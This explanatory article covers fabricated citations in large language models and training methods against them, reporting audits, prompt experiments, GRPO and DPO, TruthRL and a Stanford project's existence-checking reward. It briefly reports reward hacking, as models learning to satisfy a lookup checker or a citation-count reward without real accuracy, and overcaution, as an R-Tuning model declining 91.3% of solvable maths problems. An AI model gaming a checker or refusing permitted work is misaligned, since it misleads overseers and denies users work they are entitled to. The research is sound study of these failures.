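# Adversarial training against hallucinated citations in large language models

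## What a fabricated citation is and what adversarial training means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes answer a request for sources with references to papers, court cases or web pages that do not exist. Such a reference is a fabricated citation, which many researchers call a "hallucinated citation". Adversarial training is one family of attempted remedies, in which developers look for the inputs on which a model does worst and train it on those.

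A paper at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing, contains an example. It cites "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback", by Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, in volume 10 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, 2022, pages 1–15. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, looked for this article and found that it does not exist. The journal is real, and 2022 is the right year for volume 10. But the volume opens with a different article, Chang and Bergen's *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022), which fills pages 1 to 16, and the link on the reference leads to yet another paper, about a text encoder called Canine. Each part of the reference is plausible by itself. No work answers to the whole, and that makes it fabricated. (It does not prove that a model wrote it. Sakai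 and colleagues point out that authors also copy bad entries from Google Scholar and reference managers.)

### Wrong details and missing support

A metadata error is a smaller fault, in which the work exists but the reference gets the year, the volume or some other detail wrong. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for six literature reviews on mental disorders in June 2025 and checked all 176 references by hand. They accepted a reference as real if they could find a publication that closely matched its title and authors. By that rule, 35 references (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real ones, 64 contained errors, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article. A working DOI was poor evidence that a reference was real. Of the 35 fabricated references,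 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs worked but led to unrelated articles.

Newer chatbots with web search fabricate far fewer citations. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 720 answers to medical questions from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in July 2026. Of the 7,676 citations it matched to a study, 3.0% had metadata errors. Another 23 citations, all from Claude, matched no publication. The tasks differ, so the fall from 19.9% to about 0.3% is only a rough measure of progress, but access to search is the most likely reason for most of the fall.

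The line between a metadata error and a fabrication is less sharp than these numbers suggest. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue, but with every author wrong and a page number on which no paper begins. The audit classed it as hallucinated. Sakai and colleagues' rule would class it the same way, because they allow at most one mismatch among key attributes such as title, authors, venue and pages. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for reference checking, likewise labels any reference with errors in two or more fields as hallucinated. But if a fabricated citation is one that identifies no existing work, the audit's reference has serious metadata errors but isn't fabricated, since a reader who searches for the title will find the paper. Two fabrication rates are comparable only if the people who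 measured them separated fabrications from metadata errors in the same way.

An unsupported citation points to a real work that does not back the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such cases into nine categories. In one of their examples, the source reports side effects in 30% of participants, but the citing sentence says 50%. In another, a finding about Twitter becomes a finding about all social media. Looking up the reference in an index will not catch either error, because the reference itself can be correct. Human writers make such errors too. A 2015 review of medical journals, which Liu and colleagues cite, found some error in 25.4% of quotations. It is also harder to judge consistently whether a work supports a claim than whether it exists. When two annotators independently sorted 49 of the distorted citations by type of error, their agreement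 was 0.63 on Cohen's kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect.

### How common fabrication is in published work

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest count, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing; bioRxiv for biology; SSRN for the social sciences) and a one-in-ten sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

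*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes a check that judged whether a reference existed by its title alone and left out the 18.2% of references that had no title. The first step searched for each title in a combined copy of two large open indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for some misspelling, and matched 95.1% of references. A small language model then removed items that were not academic works and re-read titles that the software had garbled, which left 1.54% unmatched. The last step was a Google Scholar search, which a title passed if Google Scholar listed the work itself or if at least three other records cited it.

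What survives all this is merely unmatched. Some of it is obscure or badly parsed, and such cases existed long before chatbots. So Zhao and colleagues took the unmatched rate of November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline, adjusted for differences between the venues cited, and counted only the excess above it as hallucinated. These are their estimates for August 2025 (the PubMed Central count appears to be scaled up from the sample):

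| Corpus | Share of references fabricated | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The figure of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is a projection, because the data stop in August and the remaining months are filled in from an exponential curve. The baseline method also assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed level after 2022. To test the estimates, students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each corpus, and the estimated share of fabrications fell within the margin of error every time. With samples of 100, that margin is nearly twenty points wide, so the test rules out little beyond large errors. Matching by title alone also leads to undercounting, since it misses every reference that attaches false details to a real title. Zhao and colleagues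 regard their total as a lower bound, which seems fair.

The rates are highest in the social sciences and computer science, in papers by small teams, and in papers whose prose shows statistical signs of machine writing. Last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers. Most of the growth came from papers in which fewer than a tenth of the references were unmatched, so a reviewer who spot-checks five references will usually miss the fabricated one. Papers with mostly unmatched references stayed rare outside SSRN.

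Other audits show why any such number should be treated with caution. Sakai and colleagues found 2,950 conference papers with at least one suspicious title, and after checking by hand they confirmed a fabrication in 295. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Nearly all of those cases came from errors in extracting text from PDFs, and the corrected figure is 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references.

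A second large audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues in *The Lancet*, found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in PubMed Central, as Tay, of Singapore Management University's library, reports. That is about four in 100,000, far below Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for the same archive. The rates differ partly because 0.27% describes one late month. Another reason is probably that the Topaz group verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits. Both audits found that fabricated references are becoming more common. In the Topaz data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

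### The formula behind adversarial training

Adversarial training has a standard definition, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the formula, *x* is an input and *y* is its right answer, both drawn from a dataset *D*. δ is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes that an adversary may make. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the answers of a model with parameters θ get worse. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change, 𝔼 averages that loss over the data, and the outer minimum means choosing θ to make the average as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between finding a harmful δ for the current model and updating the model on the changed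 input with the right answer. The search is repeated because each update changes the model.

The formula comes from work on image classifiers, where *S* contains changes to pixels too slight for a person to notice.

This formulation has to be adapted for references. If the model's output is a reference, its input is a request for one, and the allowed change is a different request: a more obscure topic, a narrower question, or a demand for twenty sources where the field has five. In the GPT-4o experiment, for example, Linardon and colleagues kept their prompts fixed and changed only the disorder, and the model fabricated 4 of 68 references on major depression but 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder. The set of allowed changes, *S*, has no natural boundary here, because the distance between two questions is a matter of judgment, whereas a change in pixels can be measured. Whoever trains the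 model therefore has to decide which questions are fair. There is also no single right answer *y*, since many papers might suit a request and sometimes the correct response is abstention, that is, declining to give a reference. The loss therefore has to be computed by looking up whatever the model wrote.

If the model under training is a detector, which classifies references as real or fake, its input is the reference and the allowed change is an edit, such as an invented title or a swapped author. An edit that turns a real reference into a fake one changes the correct answer, and the adversary tries to make that edit as inconspicuous as possible. With images, by contrast, the change leaves the correct answer the same, so a classifier should still label a doctored photograph of a cat as a cat.

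Adversarial training offers a weaker guarantee for text than for images. For images, a low worst-case loss would mean that no allowed change fools the model. Mądry and colleagues could approach that guarantee because pixel values vary smoothly, which let them follow the slope of the loss to a near-worst change. Because sentences do not vary smoothly, a search through questions only samples *S*, and a model that passes may still fail on questions the search did not try.

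### What the name covers in work on citations

Researchers use the term "adversarial training" for three different procedures. The simplest is to collect adversarial questions, which are questions likely to make a model fabricate citations, and train the model to answer them with real references or abstain. If the developers collect the questions only once, they have solved the inner maximum for the model as it was before training, and the trained model may have new weak spots.

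Another procedure trains detectors on corrupted references, which are real references altered on purpose. These don't need separate labeling, because whoever altered them knows which are fake. Researchers can create unsupported citations in the same way. Liu and colleagues built part of their dataset, VeriCite, by having annotators distort accurate citing sentences. However, fakes made by a person or a script may not resemble those a language model produces.

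Training two models against each other comes closest to the formula. One model produces fakes or hard questions, the other detects or answers them, and each learns from the other's successes. The inner search therefore adapts as the model it attacks improves.

A model can be trained with a reward each time a fixed checker (a program that looks references up) finds its reference in an index. This is adversarial only in a loose sense, because nobody searches for hard inputs and the checker never adapts. But the model in effect becomes the checker's adversary, because any output that passes is rewarded, whether or not the reference is real. A checker that tested only whether the DOI works would have passed 21 of GPT-4o's 35 fabrications.

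### Base models, post-training, DPO and GRPO

A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the heading "References", it continues with strings that look like references. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning on sample answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

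*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a way to train a model on preferences without reinforcement learning or a separate model to assign rewards. Each training example has a prompt and two answers, one preferred and one rejected. For citations, the preferred answer might name an existing paper and the rejected one an invented paper. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, comparing both with their probabilities under a frozen copy of the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that this copy limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

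GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model. The model being trained writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version in which a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

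Suppose a model answers a request for a source four times. One answer names a real paper, two name invented papers, and one abstains. If the real paper gets a reward of 1 and the other answers get 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The real paper then has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58, so training discourages the abstention as much as each invention. If the abstention gets 0.5 instead, the advantages become +1.51 for the real paper, +0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each invention.

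The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of rewards. If all four answers are fabricated, all four rewards are 0, no answer scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If only one answer in a group of eight is real, its advantage is +2.65, larger than in the group of four. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. The most useful adversarial question for GRPO is therefore one on which the model usually, but not always, fabricates a citation.

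## Questions that provoke invented references, and training on them

The simplest way to make a model fabricate citations is to ask it for citations. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models questions from four academic fields, with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers to questions without the request contained no formal citations, though Naser's software applied stricter criteria to those answers and so may have missed a passing mention of an author. An adversary can make the request harder to satisfy, for example by demanding more references or only recent ones.

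Most of the models in these experiments had no access to search, and many date from 2024 and 2025, so their absolute rates of invented references are a poor guide to current chatbots. The differences between types of question are more useful because they show where to look for a model's weaknesses.

### Asking for more references

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, asked nine open-weight models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. In all nine, the share of references with a correct title fell as the number requested rose. For the instruction-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, it was 55.2% at five, 43.1% at ten and 34.4% at fifteen. Errors were least common in the first two references of a list, jumped at the third and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues infer that a model first lists the works it recalls most reliably and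 then runs out of them. Citation style made no significant difference across the eight they tried.

*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models for exactly 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of computer science and, unlike Chen and colleagues, found that the number requested had no consistent effect. It judged references by title alone, but that can't explain the disagreement, because title accuracy fell in Chen and colleagues' data too. The range of list lengths may explain it. If only the first two references are reliable, they make up 40% of a list of five, 20% of a list of ten and 7% of a list of thirty, so much of the drop in accuracy occurs by ten. *GhostCite* also told the models not to return an empty list. A model that could recall only three suitable papers when asked for ten had to invent the other seven or break the instructions.

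A demand for references also changes the kind of error. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims in the text itself. The sample averages only nine documents per system, too few to reliably estimate the size of either effect. Still, the pattern suggests that training on fabrication rates alone is risky, because a model can lower its rate by making the same dubious claims without sources.

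### Date limits and broad surveys

The most systematic comparison comes from Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* They gave four models 144 questions from six groups of disciplines and asked for a paragraph with a reference list. Each question came in five versions:

- a plain request for five references
- the same request, limited to a range of publication years
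- a survey of the literature in three or four categories, with eight references
- a plain request plus an instruction not to claim access to memorized training documents, which imitates the policies of some commercial writing assistants ("non-disclosure")
- all three constraints together, with eight references

A program looked up the resulting 17,443 references in the indexes Crossref and Semantic Scholar and classified each as existing, fabricated or unresolved. Each cell below shows the percentage of references that exist, followed by the percentage that are fabricated. The rest are unresolved.

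| Model | Plain | Date range | Survey | Non-disclosure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1 / 15.7 | 11.9 / 34.7 | 47.5 / 16.1 | 34.9 / 16.5 | 10.6 / 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.5 / 28.1 | 1.9 / 45.1 | 20.3 / 30.2 | 17.5 / 31.7 | 0.5 / 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 / 36.9 | 1.1 / 39.4 | 3.8 / 43.6 | 4.5 / 39.8 | 0.8 / 38.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0 / 44.2 | 1.4 / 45.5 | 2.0 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 41.0 | 0.1 / 50.7 |

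The date range did the most harm. Every range ended in 2025, and the median length was five years. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 first came out in 2024, so some of the literature in the range did not exist when their developers trained them. Even so, at most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the range, so a program that checked only the dates would have flagged almost none of them. Adding the other two constraints lowered Claude's share of existing references only slightly, from 11.9% to 10.6%.

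In two other experiments, recent references were also more often fabricated or invalid. Naser's study counted 74.1% of references as fabricated when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" ones, against 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" ones, and the rate was higher for recent references in all ten models. Both figures are well above the 41.7% for Naser's whole dataset, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. In Xu and colleagues' data, the invalid share rose with the publication year given in the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.75% for 2025.

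Asking for a survey had opposite effects on different models. The share of Claude's references that exist rose by about nine percentage points, while Qwen's fell by seven and its fabrication rate reached 54.7%, the highest in the experiment. Zhao, Tang and Qian suggest that Claude could recall enough real references to answer a broad question with famous papers, while a model that can recall fewer soon has to invent them. The survey version also asked for eight references instead of five, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a broader question from the effect of requesting more references.

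The non-disclosure instruction mostly moved references from "existing" to "unresolved". The models left out more DOIs under this instruction, so the program had to rely on title searches more often. Some of the apparent decline in accuracy may therefore have occurred only because the references were harder to verify.

### Topics with little or no literature

Fabrication also rises where a model has seen less of the literature. Linardon and colleagues showed this for mental disorders in an experiment with GPT-4o, and Naser found fabrication rates from 26.6% in language processing and AI to 50.1% in structural engineering. Xu and colleagues found a wider spread within computer science, from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries.

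In the most extreme case, the adversary asks about something on which no work exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, included 300 such questions in a set of 900, after searching four indexes and finding nothing close to the requested work. Any reference in the answer to such a question is fabricated and abstention is always correct, so nobody has to look up the model's output during training. But if the search missed a real paper because it was unindexed, the question would teach the model to deny that the paper exists.

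### False claims with a fake source

An adversary can also put the fake source in the question. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) presents FalseCite, a dataset of 82,000 false claims. Of these, 47,000 come from a fact-checking dataset and 35,000 are built from wrong answers to science exam questions. Each claim appears both alone and with an invented attribution. For example, the false claim that the Backstreet Boys formed in 1998 is attributed to experts at PopCulture.com. Mao and colleagues chose the sources either at random or by similarity of topic.

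The attributions raised the share of answers labelled as hallucinated in all three models. With a random source, the share rose from 24.0% to 63.6% for GPT-4o-mini, from 34.6% to 53.3% for Mistral-7B, and from 62.5% to 77.9% for Falcon-7B. With a matched source, it rose to 61.0%, 45.8% and 70.8%, respectively.

These figures count answers that accept or elaborate a false claim, not citations fabricated by the model, since the fake source comes from the dataset. The labels are also weak. Another model, GPT-4.1, assigned them without internet access, and it was right 75.2% of the time on a separate test. In one case, Mistral attributed to *The Wall Street Journal* a report that the Golden State Warriors play only in California. No such article exists, but GPT-4.1 rated the claim plausible and did not mark the answer as hallucinated. It did mark answers as hallucinated when the source was obviously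 unsuitable. That alone could explain why random sources seemed to do more harm than matched ones, and perhaps part of the overall rise.

In an earlier test, reported in *REASONS*, Tilwani, Saxena and colleagues (2024) also gave models misleading details. They showed models a sentence from a paper and asked which work it cited, allowing them to answer "pass" if they didn't know. For 200 sentences, they swapped the title or abstract supplied with the question for one from a similar paper. With swapped titles, a preview version of GPT-4 passed on 96% of the sentences, whereas Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B never passed and had hallucination rates of 95% and 98%. (The rate combines wrong answers with the share of wrong words.) GPT-4's result is weak evidence that it noticed the swap, because it also passed on 89% of sentences in a test that supplied no extra details.

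### Four verdicts on one reference

Studies of invented references define them differently, and the definitions affect the rates as much as some of the prompts do. For example, a reference with the right title, year and venue but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80 under Zhao, Tang and Qian's system, which gives 60% to the title, 20% to authors, 15% to year and 5% to venue. Their threshold is 0.85, so the reference is left unresolved. Naser gives 60% to the title and 20% each to authors and year, with a threshold of 80 out of 100, so the same reference counts as real. Xu and colleagues check only the title and would also accept it. Chen and colleagues score each part separately and would record one error.

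The hallucination rate Naser reports depends heavily on the score threshold. Of the references counted as hallucinated in the main results, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had a model with web search check 75 of these, and 71 turned out to be real, so many of the "hallucinations" were probably real works with metadata errors. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the hallucination rate for the whole dataset from 41.7% to 17.4%.

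Zhao, Tang and Qian's fabrication rates, by contrast, are too low. They checked 100 references by hand, including 35 that the program had left unresolved, and 16 of those 35 were fabricated. If that proportion holds for all unresolved references, Claude's fabrication rate is about 37% for plain requests and 59% with a date range, compared with the 15.7% and 34.7% in the table. Date limits increase fabrication under either count.

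### Turning the questions into training data

To train on these questions, a developer needs a target for each one, either a correct reference or, if none exists, an abstention. The choice is harder when a correct reference exists but the model doesn't know it, because training on that reference can teach the model to guess. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw this effect on short factual questions in *TruthRL*. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 75.2% of questions on average, up from 53.1%. The researchers attribute the rise to training on answers outside the model's knowledge.

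One way around this is to test what the model knows before training it, as a method called R-Tuning does. In Wei and colleagues' implementation, the developer samples 256 answers to each question and, if none is right, sets the training target to "I don't know". These labels describe the model before training, though, and its knowledge may change during training.

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores whatever the current model writes. But under GRPO, a group of equally bad answers provides no training signal, and the most effective adversarial questions produce many such groups. If each answer is a single reference and 1.9% of references are real, as for GPT-4o with a date range, about 86% of groups of eight contain no real reference. At Claude's rate of 11.9%, about 36% of groups contain none. Rewarding abstention helps because one abstention among seven invented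 references then scores higher than the rest, but the model has to abstain occasionally before training can reinforce it.

### The three-way reward in TruthRL

TruthRL uses GRPO with this reward:

$$r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains}\\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the model's guess is right with probability *p*, guessing earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, and abstaining earns 0. Guessing therefore pays only when *p* is above 50%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, guessing would pay at any probability above zero. (Under GRPO, +1, 0 and −1 give the same advantages as the rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 in the earlier example.)

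If abstention earns *a* instead of 0, the break-even probability is (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with Llama 3.1 8B and retrieved documents to read:

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even probability | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

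The results fit the arithmetic. Before training, the same model got 43.5% of the questions wrong and 48.8% right, so training with the neutral reward led to fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

Without retrieved documents, nearly all of the improvement came from Llama abstaining more often. Averaged over four benchmarks, its wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. A two-way reward, which scored abstentions the same as wrong answers, raised correct answers to 36.7% but eliminated abstentions and raised wrong answers to 63.3%.

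Wei and colleagues tested only answers of a few words, not references. Another language model compared each answer with a known solution. For a bibliography, a 50% threshold looks too low, because a model that was 60% sure of each of ten references would include them all, and on average four would be wrong. If a correct reference scores +1 and an abstention scores 0, a 90% threshold requires a penalty of −9 for each fabrication. A list also needs partial abstention, so that a model asked for twenty sources can give only the five it knows.

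### Needless refusals and untried tricks

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn to refuse when it knows the answer. Wei and colleagues used R-Tuning to train a model on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The TruthRL model declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, so such widespread refusal is a fault of R-Tuning and not an inevitable result of teaching a model to abstain.

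TruthRL also lowered the share of correct answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B when it had no retrieved documents, from 22.7% to 18.6% on average and from 7.9% to 3.6% on MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions. Some of that loss is intended, since the reward favors abstaining over guesses that would be right less than half the time. The published averages don't separate abandoned guesses from lost knowledge. The loss could matter more for citations, because the obscure papers a cautious model would omit are often the ones a researcher most needs help finding.

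Another objection is that a model may learn to handle only the kinds of trick questions in its training set. TruthRL's results do little to answer this. On questions that invite hallucination by asking the model to compare two things, such as which is larger, wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, but these questions came from CRAG, which also supplied the training questions. The other three question-answering benchmarks were new to the model, but they also consist of short factual questions. A convincing test for citations would train a model on, say, requests with date limits and then ask it for surveys or for papers on a subject with no literature. None of these experiments did that. Survey prompts also had opposite effects on Claude and Qwen, which suggests that a set of questions that exposes one model's weaknesses may be easy for another. A developer would then have to search for new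 questions for each model, and probably again as training changes it.

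## The case for rewarding references that exist

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score the model's answers, and one proposal for references is to score only whether the cited work exists. A person can't tell a fabricated reference from a real one by reading it, but a program can look it up in a bibliographic index within seconds. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the surrounding prose is. A model trained on a large part of the scientific literature may also have learned more real references than it usually gives, in which case the right reward could get it to give more of them.

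### Why use a lookup instead of a human rater

People trust citations without checking them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed participants a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Even random citations raised trust, though trust was lower when participants checked them. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on pairs of answers, most from chatbots with web search. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations predicted a vote for an answer almost as strongly as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). A model trained on such votes would be rewarded nearly as much for citing an irrelevant source as for citing a supporting one.

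Experts are more critical raters. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform on which researchers compare answers to scientific questions, voters preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of those comparisons and found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider mix of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. The voters had access to the sources. It is therefore too strong to say that human raters cannot judge references, although none of these votes directly tests whether people notice fabricated ones.

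A better argument is that checking references by hand takes too long. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people and about a month to check 2,530 suspicious references. The experiment described below generated roughly 30,000 references in its first 1,000 training steps, if the training answers were as long as the test answers. One person working at the same pace would need about 16 years to check them. This estimate is too high because suspicious references take longer to check than ordinary ones, but even a tenth of that time would be impractical. Unpaid checking by reviewers is no substitute, because 76.7% of the reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey did not check references thoroughly. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) cites an investigation that found more than 100 fabricated references in at least 53 papers that had each passed at least three reviewers and been accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading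 machine learning conference.

A language model could do the rating more cheaply, but its ratings are less consistent than a lookup's results. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic scorer that splits an answer into claims and compares each with search results. Two runs on the same answers extracted identical claims less than half the time. Replacing the grading model changed up to a third of the grades on a set of short questions. A lookup gives the same result every time unless the index changes or the connection fails.

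A reward that merely counts citations can quickly go wrong. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, but the share of correct answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model reached its 256-token limit before stating an answer. In a set of the trained model's answers, every case name that the researchers' software extracted had a plausible form, so checking the form could not have separated real cases from invented ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that citations need to be checked against a case database.

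### Does the model have real references to recall?

Rewarding references that exist can help only if the model sometimes produces one, because GRPO raises the probability of answers the model already gives. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) report some encouraging results on short factual questions. They rewarded three small models for correct answers and removed any test question about a fact in the training set. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Under the same conditions, DPO improved each score by about a point or less. The untrained models could usually produce the answers that training made reliable if they were given 256 attempts per question, so training mostly made existing knowledge easier to reach.

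The exception was SimpleQA, a set of unusually hard questions. Llama answered 5.4% of them correctly before training and 4.7% afterwards. Citing an obscure paper is probably more like answering a SimpleQA question than answering a popular search query, so this kind of training should help most with famous papers.

### How Goyal's checker works

The main test of an existence reward is a Stanford course project by Goyal (2026), *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. Its checker is a modified version of CheckIfExist, the free tool that Abbonato built for authors and reviewers. It works in four steps:

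1. The program extracts the numbered references from the end of the answer. If it has already checked a reference, it reuses the earlier verdict.
2. If the reference has a DOI, the program looks it up in Crossref, a registry of scholarly works. A DOI that leads to the stated title earns a confidence of 100. One that leads to a different title earns 50, which is a fail.
3. If there is no DOI, or the lookup doesn't work, the program searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and authors.
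4. The program scores the candidates it finds. The reference passes if the best candidate's title similarity is above 70 and its confidence is at least 70.

The score in the last step is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2t+a}{3} + y + 0.3\,j$$

where *t*, *a* and *j* measure the similarity of the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100. The year bonus *y* is 40 for an exact match, 15 for a year that is off by one and 5 for a year that is off by two. Confidence cannot exceed 100 for a Crossref record or 90 for an OpenAlex record.

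Among 47 references that Goyal already knew to be real or fake, the checker accepted no fakes and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones, partly because the indexes are incomplete. It accepted 35 references in total, so at most 12 were fake, too few to show that it rarely accepts a fake.

Some fakes would probably pass under this formula. Suppose a model takes a real nine-word title, changes one word, invents all the authors and gets the year right. The title similarity, measured by shared words, is 80, so the reference gets 53 for the title and 40 for the year, a total well above the threshold. A reference with a correct title and year passes whoever its authors are. Abbonato's published formula is stricter about authors. It subtracts half a point for each point of missing author similarity, so a perfect title with entirely wrong authors scores at most 50.

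### The reward and the training

For each answer, Goyal's reward is

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where *N* is the number of references, *k* is the number of sentences without a citation and |*S*| is the total number of sentences. If the answer has no references, *R* is −1. The possible scores run from −2.1, when every reference fails and no sentence has a citation, to +1, when every reference passes and every sentence has one. An answer with two valid references out of eight scores −1.25 before the deduction for uncited sentences, and one with five out of nine scores −0.33.

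Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 1,479 questions about the pandemic from COVID-QA, after removing questions that didn't call for a synthesis of sources. The model wrote four answers to each question without access to search. The reward gives partial credit for a list, which partly avoids groups in which every answer earns the same score. About 10% of the 8B model's groups had no variation in reward early in training, and this later fell to 2%.

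The test used 40 questions from another medical set, MedAESQA, with four answers to each (160 answers in total). The fabrication rate below is the share of references that failed the checker, so it includes some real works that the checker couldn't find.

| Training step | Average reward | Fabrication rate | References per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | −1.56 | 85.5% | 7.2 |
| 250 | −1.46 | 81.6% | 7.6 |
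| 500 | −1.46 | 81.0% | 7.3 |
| 750 | −1.31 | 76.7% | 7.7 |
| 1,000 (first run) | −1.36 | 79.2% | 7.6 |
| 1,000 (second run) | −1.33 | 77.8% | 7.6 |
| 1,250 (second run) | −1.38 | 79.2% | 7.5 |
| 1,479 (second run) | −1.41 | 79.7% | 7.7 |

The second run resumed from step 750 with a constant learning rate, to test whether the first had stalled because its learning rate was shrinking towards zero. Its performance declined too. The decline is small enough to be chance, though a 3-billion-parameter Llama also did best at step 750. One possible explanation, Goyal suggests, is that the model drifts too far from its starting point and forgets some real references.

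The number of verified references rose 71%, from 168 before training to 287 at step 750, while the number that failed the check fell only from about 990 to 945. The model mostly added real references, and a reader would still see nearly as many dubious ones.

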